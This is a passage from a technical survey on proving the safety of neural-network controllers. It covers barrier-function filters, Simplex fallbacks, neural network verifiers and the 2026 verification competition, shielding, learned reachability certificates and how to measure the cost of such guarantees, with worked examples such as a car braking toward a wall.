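Setting both constants to 0.25 repairs the rule for speeds up to 20 m/s, because inside its safe set it then never requires braking harder than 5 m/s². But the set then requires a gap of 80 m at 20 m/s, twice the stopping distance. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for linear systems that certify whether the optimisation will always have a solution, help to choose the constant in the last condition, and detect cases where no value of that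 constant would work. The best remedy for the car is a function that already includes the braking limit, such as d − v²/(2B), but for complicated systems finding one may be as hard as computing the largest safe set.

Constraints can also conflict. If the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid the wall, and at 3 m/s² or less to avoid being hit by a lorry close behind, it can satisfy either constraint but not both. The proof therefore has to show that some command satisfies all the constraints at once.

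Predictive filters meet the same problem when the real system drifts slightly from the model and reaches a state where no plan exists. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation that allows constraint violations but penalises them. This optimisation always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. It helps when the system can violate a constraint slightly without causing harm, such as when a car crosses a line painted a metre from the edge of a road. It does not help a car that no longer has enough distance to stop. Solvers can also finish too late, so a filter that relies on one should always have a stored command ready.

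### Giving the learned controller more room

Simplex avoids these difficulties because it does not solve an optimisation problem while the system runs. However, engineers usually underestimate the region from which the trusted controller can recover, so the decision module takes over too early. Jäger and colleagues enlarge this region for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement.

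They first use the robot's information about the path ahead. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how the path bends, and a region valid for every possible bend is small. They therefore compute a separate region for each range of curvature in advance, and while driving, the robot needs to be only in the regions for the bends just ahead. Second, they use several trusted controllers and accept a command if any of these controllers could recover afterwards. From 24 candidates, which each took about 100 minutes to analyse, they chose one that drives at 1 m/s and recovers from more states, and one that drives at 1.5 m/s.

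To prevent chattering, the module returns control only after the robot has entered an inner region around the path. During a recovery, it may switch trusted controllers, but only to one with a shorter guaranteed recovery time, which limits the number of switches.

Jäger and colleagues first ran 1,000 simulations of each arrangement, using the same equations as the proofs, and reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds in each simulation. With both trusted controllers available, the module took over when the robot was on average 0.439 m from the path. With only one, it took over at 0.406 m or 0.392 m, depending on which one. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. Adding a second trusted controller therefore let the untrusted one keep control only about a tenth farther from the path.

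In the simulations, predicting the state one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. On the real robot, this allowed deviations of up to 11.44 m because the equations ignored wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting ten periods ahead kept the robot within the limit when it had one trusted controller, but with two it broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Predicting fifteen periods ahead kept every deviation below 0.69 m.

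Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network that had learned from human driving steer the robot around an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 12 control periods. The module intervened briefly about once per run over three runs, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. Decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a control period of 50 milliseconds. The proof does not establish how far ahead a robot with slipping wheels must predict. They found a sufficient horizon by experiment, and they propose to include slip and motor delay in the offline analysis so that a proof can determine the horizon.

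## Proving properties of the network itself

A network verifier analyzes a network before deployment, whereas a safety filter checks each command as it arrives, without examining the network that produced it. Engineers give the verifier a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier may prove that every input in the region leads to an output that meets the condition, find a counterexample (an input in the region whose output violates the condition), or run out of time.

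### A network with two units

Engineers call units that output max(0, z) ReLUs. A very small network of them computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the condition is that y is at least −0.5.

The simplest method tracks a range for each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit outputs between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts y between −1 and 2, which does not prove the condition. In fact y cannot be −1, because the inputs would have to add up to 0 and also differ by 1. The method includes −1 because the ranges don't record that both units read the same inputs.

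Splitting the problem by the sign of x₁ − x₂ restores that information:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is also at least 0.

So y is never negative, which is more than the condition requires.

A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the square of inputs into four equal squares, simple ranges give y ≥ −0.5 in each, which is just enough. But this method never proves that y ≥ 0, because in a square of side h at the corner where both inputs are 0, the ranges give only y ≥ −h. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input produces 4 pieces for two inputs, 32 for five, and 2^3072 for a small colour image with 3,072 numbers. Splitting inputs therefore suits controllers that read a few sensors, while networks that read images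 are better suited to splitting units.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

Linear bound propagation loses less information than ranges do, because it records how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU is then bent at zero, and it lies below the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

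It also lies above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first unit outputs exactly x₁ + x₂. The second has l = −1 and u = 1, so it outputs at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. This proves the condition without splitting. In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and replaces each unit with one of its lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain.

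If the condition were y ≥ −0.4, the linear bound would be inconclusive and the verifier would use branch-and-bound. It splits on an undecided unit and computes new linear bounds for each case. Within each case, that unit's graph is straight rather than bent, so it no longer needs an approximation. The verifier drops every case in which the bounds prove the condition and splits the others again. Swisa and Katz used a learned agent to choose which unit to split on. The verifier α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slopes α to tighten the bounds and includes the constraints from earlier splits in the bounds.

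### Why the problem is NP-hard

At worst, each undecided unit doubles the number of cases. No known method always avoids this, because a network can encode any satisfiability problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test networks built to encode such problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The encoding needs only one layer of units. Let an input of 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false". The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of such units, one per clause, so that y₁ is 1 exactly when the formula is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 could make y₁ equal 1 even when no assignment makes the formula true, so a second output y₂ adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables.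 Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some input then gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, so network verification is NP-hard.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that every network is hard to verify. Four tools in the 2026 competition gave the right answer for all 100 of these test networks, which encode formulas with up to 100 variables.

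### The aircraft benchmark

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers compressed the very large table of rules in the original design by a factor of 1,000 into 45 networks with 300 units each. The system selects a network based on its previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and advises either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Researchers check, for example, that the network advises a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

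Earlier solvers treated each unit as a choice between two formulas, and the number of combinations soon became unmanageable. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that handles the ReLU directly, as an additional kind of constraint in the simplex method for linear problems. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) lists lazy splitting of units among the solver's optimisations. The solver could verify networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, including the ACAS Xu prototype. However, some properties took days to verify, and some runs never finished.

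In 2026 three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property in the benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A deliberately simple tool, which looks for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds without splitting, settled 92. The benchmark is now too easy to show which of the best tools is stronger.

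### What the 2026 competition solved

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams the year before, one of which withdrew. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points, with 3,373 questions in total. The five best tools were:

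| Tool | Score | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, settled every question in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck, whose code was largely the work of a language model, came close behind. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools again combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound.

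The next table gives the size of some of the networks and the best result on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 200 (disputable) |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 36 |
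| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 178 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Each VGG16 question concerns small changes to a single photograph, sometimes to a single pixel, and a proof covers only that photograph. In another benchmark, the network must recognise an object while the camera moves by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The safety certificates, by contrast, must satisfy their conditions over the whole bounded set of states, and those networks have at most six inputs and a few thousand parameters. None of the benchmarks includes a network with a billion parameters.

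No tool proved any of the properties of the traffic-sign networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45, and the other nine remain open. On six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, the same tool settled 38 of 60 questions, although the organisers had chosen 18 of the 60 because it had already failed on them with a limit of 1,000 seconds. One of these classifiers labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% that the label stays correct under every change of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale.

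The vision transformer result is less certain. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, whereas α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark excludes most cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that declared everything proved would also have scored 200. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, so its proofs here need confirmation.

### From the network to the vehicle

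A network can have every property on the list and still steer an aircraft into a collision. For example, one property requires the network to command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternates between left and right turns every second satisfies this property at every moment, but the aircraft flies almost straight on. Properties like this, which researchers call open-loop, describe a single run of the network. A collision depends on many runs in a row and on how the aircraft responds to each, so engineers need a closed-loop analysis, which includes the aircraft's motion.

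Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis under favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. Their method works backwards from the collisions, much like the computation of a shield:

1. Divide the states that count as a near mid-air collision into small cells.
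2. For each cell and each advisory, compute all the states from which the aircraft would have reached the cell one second later.
3. Run the network on those states and keep the ones in which it would have given that advisory. To make their number finite, round positions, speeds and headings to a grid first.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until one of them lies outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, where an encounter begins.

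If no states are left for any cell, the system with rounding is safe. But Bak and Tran found paths that led back to the start of an encounter. They refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also allow a near collision. They proved the rounded system safe under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, but that proof covers the original networks only if engineers build the rounding into the system.

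Most closed-loop tools compute a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in after each step. These sets can also include states the vehicle could never reach, and the overestimates accumulate, so the tools usually guarantee only seconds of operation. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. They avoid the problem by using separate proofs about the physics and the network, as in the crosswind example. Differential dynamic logic is the basis of KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used to establish the braking condition for the train.

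For the car approaching a wall, a verifier would try to prove that the network's command meets the same braking condition at every gap and speed in the safe set. If it succeeds, the proof in KeYmaera X already covers the network, and the verifier does not have to simulate any motion.

Because the condition is not linear, Teuber and colleagues replace each curve with straight lines that enclose it and pass the linear problem to an ordinary verifier. A counterexample may then be an artefact of the approximation. But a ReLU network is exactly linear in a region around each counterexample, so a second solver can check the original condition throughout that region. Teuber and colleagues also group the cases by input region to avoid repeating work. For their aircraft example, the grouping reduced the separate queries from as many as 39 trillion to about 19,000.

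In that example, networks with 270 units advise pilots to climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues considered encounters with an aircraft in level flight and treated each previous advisory as a separate case. The networks were provably safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend". They were unsafe in the other six cases, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each. In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb and then reverses its advice, and a near collision follows six seconds later. Each analysis took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours. The proofs leave out the advisory "clear of conflict". When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, the two safe cases also had counterexamples.

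### Filtering only where the proof fails

A verifier that lists a network's unsafe regions also identifies where the network needs no supervision. Verification-guided shielding therefore runs a shield only where the network has not been proved safe.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. On the simpler task, the five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials each, but a verifier found inputs on which every one of them chooses an unsafe action. A shield that checked every decision prevented all collisions but made the agents 31 to 40 times slower.

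To reduce this cost, a program called ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes and tests random points in each. If some points are unsafe, it either splits the box further or marks it as unsafe. A sound verifier then tries to prove that the boxes without unsafe points are safe. Finally, the method merges the unsafe boxes (there were about 60,000) into fewer, larger ones so that the agent can quickly tell whether it is inside one. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

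On the simpler task, the shield then ran for 29% to 45% of decisions, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. The proofs took about two hours per agent. On the other task, the slowdown fell from a factor of 4.4 to 4.8 down to a factor of 1.5 to 3.6. Corsi, Amir and colleagues skipped the sound verifier on that task to save time, so the guarantee rests on the random tests and is only probabilistic.

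Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, apply the idea to robots that act on camera images and instructions in everyday language, using models far too large to verify. The large model produces a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines these with readings from safety sensors, such as distances to obstacles, and selects the action. The verification covers only the small network, but it considers every list the large model could send, so a hallucination in the large model cannot invalidate the result.

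The table shows their results in simulation. The certified volume is the share of the small network's possible inputs that the analysis classified as safe. The intervention rate is the share of steps in which the shield replaced the action.

| Task | Certified volume | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat playground | 99.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.09% |
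| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

With the shield, no violations occurred in any task. But the certified volume did not predict how much the shield would interfere. The off-the-shelf model had a larger certified volume than the custom one, yet its shield intervened nine times as often and its success rate fell by 12 percentage points. Interference depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified region and what it tries to do there, which the certified volume does not measure.

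The certificates also give only a probabilistic guarantee. They come from ε-ProVe, no sound verifier confirms them, and the settings allow up to 0.5% of the certified volume to be unsafe, at 99.99% confidence. The shield is switched off throughout the certified volume. The safety rules cover one decision at a time, so someone still has to show that obeying them prevents collisions. This is easier to show for the simulated indoor robot than for an aircraft, because the robot moves at most about 6 centimetres between decisions and can turn on the spot. The method cannot handle rules that depend on recognising objects, such as keeping a glass away from the edge of a table, because they cannot be expressed using the safety sensors' readings.

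Corsi, Kim and Fox also tested a physical robot indoors, with a certified volume of 77.1%. They made 18 runs with the shield and 18 without it, and the robot reached its goal in 11 runs in each set. It collided in 5 runs without the shield and in none with it. The shield was active in 7.8% of steps. With only 18 shielded runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence.

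## Learning a safety certificate and then proving it

When nobody can derive the safe set by hand, exact reachability can compute it on a grid, but the grid soon becomes too large as state variables are added. A robot arm with six state variables would need a trillion grid points at 100 per variable. A neural network with two layers of 32 units can describe a set in six variables with about 1,300 parameters, but engineers then have to prove that the description is correct.

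### Two conditions on the network

Let V(x) be the network's output for state x, where zero or less means "safe" (the opposite sign to the barrier functions above). Let h(x) be zero or less when x meets the safety constraint, and let f(x) be the state one step later if the fallback acts. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, require two things of every state x:

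1. if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0;
2. if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition ensures that every state the network labels safe meets the constraint. The second makes the set of these states invariant under the fallback, so the constraint holds forever.

In the example of the car approaching a wall, the fallback is full braking at 5 m/s² and each step lasts half a second. The car needs a gap of 0.1v² to stop. If the network has learned to label the car safe whenever the gap is at least 0.09v², it will label it safe at 20 m/s and 36 m from the wall. After half a second of braking, the car is 26.6 m away at 17.5 m/s, but the learned rule requires 27.6 m at that speed, so the second condition fails. A rule of 0.12v² satisfies both conditions, because under full braking the required gap shrinks faster than the actual one. This rule is cautious, since it requires 48 m at 20 m/s when 40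 m is enough.

A rule can also fail even if every state it labels safe is safe. Suppose the network labels a state safe when the gap is at least 50 m, at any speed up to 20 m/s. If the car is at 20 m/s with a gap of 50 m, braking for half a second shrinks the gap to 40.6 m. The car can still stop in time, but it has left the set of states labelled safe, and the proof requires a set that the car never leaves.

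The conditions therefore hold for any set that the fallback can keep the system inside, not only the largest. They hold even for an empty set, so researchers also report the certified share, the fraction of truly safe states that the network labels safe. Once the proof succeeds, a Simplex arrangement can use V as its test, passing a command if V is zero or less in the predicted next state.

### Training, searching, proving and retraining

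Yang and colleagues start from the equation of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with the fallback choosing every command, V(x) = max{h(x), V(f(x))}. They train the network on random states to reduce the difference between the two sides. Because this training often fails to converge, they use a discounted version,

V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), V(f(x))}, with γ = 0.9.

Discounting gives later failures less weight, which makes the labelled set too large. For a braking car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the exact solution of the discounted equation is about −0.75, which means "safe", although the car needs 10 m to stop. Even perfect training would therefore produce an invalid certificate, and the next steps have to repair it:

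- A search program starts from many states that the network labels safe and follows the gradient towards violations of either condition.
- The training program adjusts the network on the violations found.
- When the search stops finding any, a solver looks for a violation anywhere in the state space.
- If the solver finds one, training resumes. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

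The search runs before the solver because each solver run finds at most one counterexample and can be slow. Verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours.

Retraining tends to shrink the labelled set, sometimes until nothing is left. Yang and colleagues counter this by training the network to include states that meet the constraint and from which the fallback enters the set in one step. Under the 0.12v² rule, a car at 47 m and 20 m/s is just outside the set, but half a second of braking brings it inside, so that state can be added safely. They also search for counterexamples along the boundary of the set, where the remaining ones are, and train the network to have fewer linear pieces, which speeds up the solver.

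The loop may still fail. The search may keep finding violations that retraining cannot remove, or the solver may keep finding violations that the search misses. The solver may also run out of time, or the set may become empty. In tests on nine control tasks with two to six state variables, the loop succeeded every time, with certified shares from 40% to 96%. The robot arm task needed 15 solver runs.

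One of the tasks shows why the proof matters. Other researchers had trained a value network, without verifying it, to filter the commands of a real robot dog. Yang and colleagues trained a network by the same method and found a starting state that it labelled safe but from which the dog later violated the constraint. The solver accepts only piecewise linear functions, so they replaced nonlinear equations of motion with small neural networks, and their own proof applies only to those approximations.

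### Searching for regions instead of points

A gradient search explores only the neighbourhood of its starting points, so it can miss violations elsewhere. When it does, the solver starts too early and wastes time finding them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, October 2026) describes a program that maps the violations first. The program tests random states against the two conditions and fits many decision trees to the results. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the program draws training examples from boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating a condition. It checks each example exactly before using it, and the solver still has to give the final proof.

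The table compares this method with the earlier loop, using value networks with two layers of 32 units. The figures are averages over three random starts, with a time limit of 150 minutes.

| System | State variables | Certified share, earlier method | Certified share, new method | Time, earlier method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
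| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Race car | 4 | none | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The clearest gains are on the race car and the robot arm. On the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the boundary of the safe set is curved, so boxes fit it poorly. Both methods certified there less than half of the safe states, so a filter would keep the cart out of more than half of the states it could safely use.

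The times are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues had reported only about 255 seconds for retraining and proof on the cart-pole and 859 seconds on the robot arm, with certified shares of about 40%. Clement and colleagues used different computers and tuned both methods for a large certified share and few solver runs rather than speed. Their method was much faster than the earlier one under those settings, but a team that can accept a smaller safe set may not see the same advantage.

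### When a loss of zero is the proof

The loop needs a solver because training uses only individual states. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (May 2026), Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues train on whole sets of states instead. At each step, their program computes a range that provably contains all the network's outputs for a set, and the loss measures how far the worst end of that range violates a condition. When the loss reaches zero, every state satisfies the conditions, so the proof is complete.

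The certificate is a function B of the system's state. It must be positive on all unsafe states, zero or less on all starting states, and falling as the system moves wherever it equals zero. A system that starts with B at zero or below can then never reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise through zero on the way.

For example, suppose a quantity x lies between −2 and 2 and drifts back towards 0 at the rate −x. It starts within 0.5 of 0, and states 1.5 or more from 0 are unsafe. The candidate B = x² − 1 meets all three conditions:

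- On the unsafe states, B lies between 1.25 and 3.
- On the starting states, B lies between −1 and −0.75.
- B can equal zero only when x is between 0.5 and 1.5 from 0. There it changes at the rate 2x · (−x) = −2x², which lies between −4.5 and −0.5, so B is falling.

For the third check, the program finds a region that contains all the points where B is zero by splitting the state space and discarding the parts where B cannot be zero. It does not need to locate the points exactly. If training had reached only B = x² − 0.2, B would be 0.05 at some starting states, so the loss would still be positive. A loss of zero means the certificate is valid, but a valid certificate can also have a positive loss because the computed ranges are often wider than the true ones.

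Set-based training succeeded in all ten attempts on each of 13 test systems with two to nine state variables, and its average time per system ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the loop of training and verification, succeeded in every attempt on ten of the systems. On a system with eight variables, FOSSIL took 48 seconds and succeeded in 80% of attempts, while set-based training took one second. FOSSIL was faster on four systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

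Set-based training also depends on choosing a suitable network and splitting the state space finely enough. For a linear system with four variables, the simplest network always worked, but deeper ones succeeded in only 30% to 90% of attempts, depending on the settings. For a system with exponential terms, the simplest network never worked. The task is easier than the one in the table above because the certificate only has to separate given starting states from given unsafe ones, whereas a filter benefits from the largest possible safe set.

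### How the proofs scale

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, measured how the time needed for an exact proof grows with the number of variables in the system. In a ReLU network, the boundary of the labelled set consists of flat pieces. Their program finds one piece, moves to neighbouring pieces until it has covered the boundary, and checks that the system never crosses any piece outwards. For networks with a single layer of 32 units, the check took 4 seconds on a system with two variables, 5 seconds with three and 88 seconds with four. With six variables, a layer of only 20 units took five and a half hours. The program also proved that 7 of the 24 trained certificates were invalid.

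Approximate bounds can make verification much faster. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies linear bound propagation to the network's slope as well as its output, and splits any region where the result is inconclusive. This method verified one network in 1.7 seconds, while dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, took 635 seconds. The paper's largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds and 9,142 regions. A smaller one, with two layers of 64 units, took 36 minutes and three million regions, so the system and its constraint can affect verification time more than the size of the network does.

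The same difficulty arises with Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles at a resting point. Such a function is zero at that point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every path, so the system can never leave a set of states where the function is below a fixed level. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge in training these functions. According to *Hyperlyve* (2026), complete branch-and-bound often requires too much computation for complex systems with more variables, so its method checks each linear region of the network separately and in parallel. Verification is also difficult near the resting point, because the function's rate of decrease shrinks to zero there and a check with a numerical tolerance cannot confirm that the function is decreasing. *Region of Attraction Estimate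 Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that one earlier method therefore guarantees stability only outside a small neighbourhood of that point.

Most of this work is unnecessary for a monotone system, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable later. The braking car is monotone if its state is its position along the road and its speed, because a car that starts further ahead and faster stays at least as far ahead and at least as fast. To prove that every car in a range of positions and speeds stops in time, we only need to check the car that starts nearest the wall at the highest speed. A swinging pendulum is not monotone, since one that starts further to the right may soon be further to the left.

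Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this property to train certificates from simulator runs, and a loss of zero again serves as the proof. On a population model, their method took 5 seconds with two variables and 10 seconds with 100. The two methods they compared it with solved the two-variable version, but with three or more variables they either failed to converge within 12 hours or ran out of memory. The largest system, a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables, took 13 minutes. These proofs require that the system is monotone, that the simulator is correct, and that raising a variable never turns an unsafe state into a safe one. Other systems can be embedded in larger monotone ones, though this can make the result more conservative.

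### A race car whose fallback crashed

Clement and colleagues used their race-car certificate to filter the steering of a one-tenth-scale car driving around obstacles. The state is the car's distance from its planned path, its angle to the path, and the free space on its left and right. The fallback steers towards the middle of the free corridor. The proposed steering commands came from a conventional path-following controller, so the certificate was the learned part of the filter.

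The first test was a detailed simulation with random obstacle positions, disturbed measurements of the corridor and heading, and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. The filter allowed for the delay by predicting the state that the previous command would produce. If the predicted state lay outside the certified set, the car braked. The path-following controller collided in all five runs, and the fallback on its own collided in four. The filtered car never collided, and the filter intervened in 58% of decisions on average.

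The proof covers only a car that starts inside the certified set and moves exactly as the model predicts, so the fallback's collisions do not contradict it. When the fallback ran on its own, no filter kept the car in that set. The model also has no steering delay. At 3 m/s, for example, a car travels 33 cm in 0.11 seconds, which is more than six of the model's 5 cm steps.

The model also assumes that the free room on each side stays constant, but an obstacle can reduce it suddenly. With the sharpest steering the model allows, the car needs about 2.5 m of road to move half a metre sideways and straighten up again. If an obstacle closer than that takes away half a metre of room, the car may be outside the certified set before the fallback reacts.

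The filtered car faced the same delays and disturbances, so the proof does not explain its zero collisions either. They are experimental evidence that the whole system, including the prediction and the emergency braking, worked under conditions that the proof leaves out. The difference from the unfiltered controller is unlikely to be luck. If the filter had no effect, all five collisions in the ten runs would happen to the unfiltered controller only once in 252 times. But with only five filtered runs, the filtered car's true collision rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Testing the braking without the certificate would help to show how much each contributed.

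The same certificate worked on a physical car, on a track the certificate had not been tuned for. The car steered around six obstacles and returned towards its path. Clement and colleagues suggest covering errors in the learned model of the fallback's motion by proving the second condition with a margin, so that the fallback has to end each step well inside the certified set. The proof would then hold for a real car whose motion differs from the model by less than the margin, but the certified set would probably be smaller.

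## Measuring what the guarantee costs

A smaller certified set is only one drawback of a guarantee. Engineers also have to put work into the design, the checker uses computing time at every decision, and the finished system may perform worse. Any of these drawbacks can be large while the others are small, so they need separate measurements.

### Four costs

Design effort includes the hours people spend on the specification and the model, and the machine time for computing the checker and proving it correct. Some of this work has to be repeated whenever the system changes. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, computed safety filters for simulated systems and then altered those systems, for example by making a pendulum heavier. Computing a new filter took 4 to 10 minutes, whereas training one of the networks took at least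 25. These times don't include the work of writing new equations of motion.

Engineers need both the average and the maximum computing time per decision, measured on the computer the system will run on. The average determines how powerful that computer must be, and the maximum determines whether a command can arrive too late. Percentage increases are hard to compare across studies because they depend on how long the network takes. A check that takes one millisecond doubles the time per decision if the network also takes one millisecond, but adds only 1% if the network takes 100.

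The fraction of safe proposed actions that the checker refuses measures how cautious it is. Someone has to judge, independently of the checker, which proposals were safe, for instance by computing the largest safe set for a small model. The share of states certified, as reported in the race-car study, can't replace this measure because it also counts states the car never visits.

Engineers can measure the performance lost to filtering by running the learned controller on the same task with and without the filter. Running the fallback alone and comparing it with the filtered controller shows whether the learned component adds anything. The unfiltered controller can be an unfair baseline, though, because it may get part of its reward by violating the specification. The best safe controller is a better baseline when it is known.

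### What an intervention rate leaves out

Many studies report only how often the filter acts. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an intervention whenever the filter changes the command by more than a small tolerance. It also reports the share of steps spent outside the safe set and the share in which the filter had to relax its own condition.

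A filter's intervention rate, the share of proposals it blocks, is not enough to tell whether the filter or the network needs work. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 proposals, a rate of 10%, and the 900 it passes are all safe. If 95 of the blocked proposals were unsafe, the filter blocked 5 of 905 safe proposals (0.6%), and the network needs more training. If only 2 were unsafe, it blocked 98 of 998 safe proposals (9.8%), and the filter needs improving. A low rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the network makes few unsafe proposals or that the filter misses them.

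Comparing interventions with crashes doesn't show how many interventions were necessary either. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, a network controlling a line of eight cars failed in 40 of 1,000 runs without a filter. The filter intervened 1,080 times, or 27 times for each failure prevented, and every state in which it intervened was unsafe. The count was high because the network proposed another unsafe command after each correction, until the cars reached a situation it could handle. For an oscillating system, Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision, so about a quarter were unnecessary.

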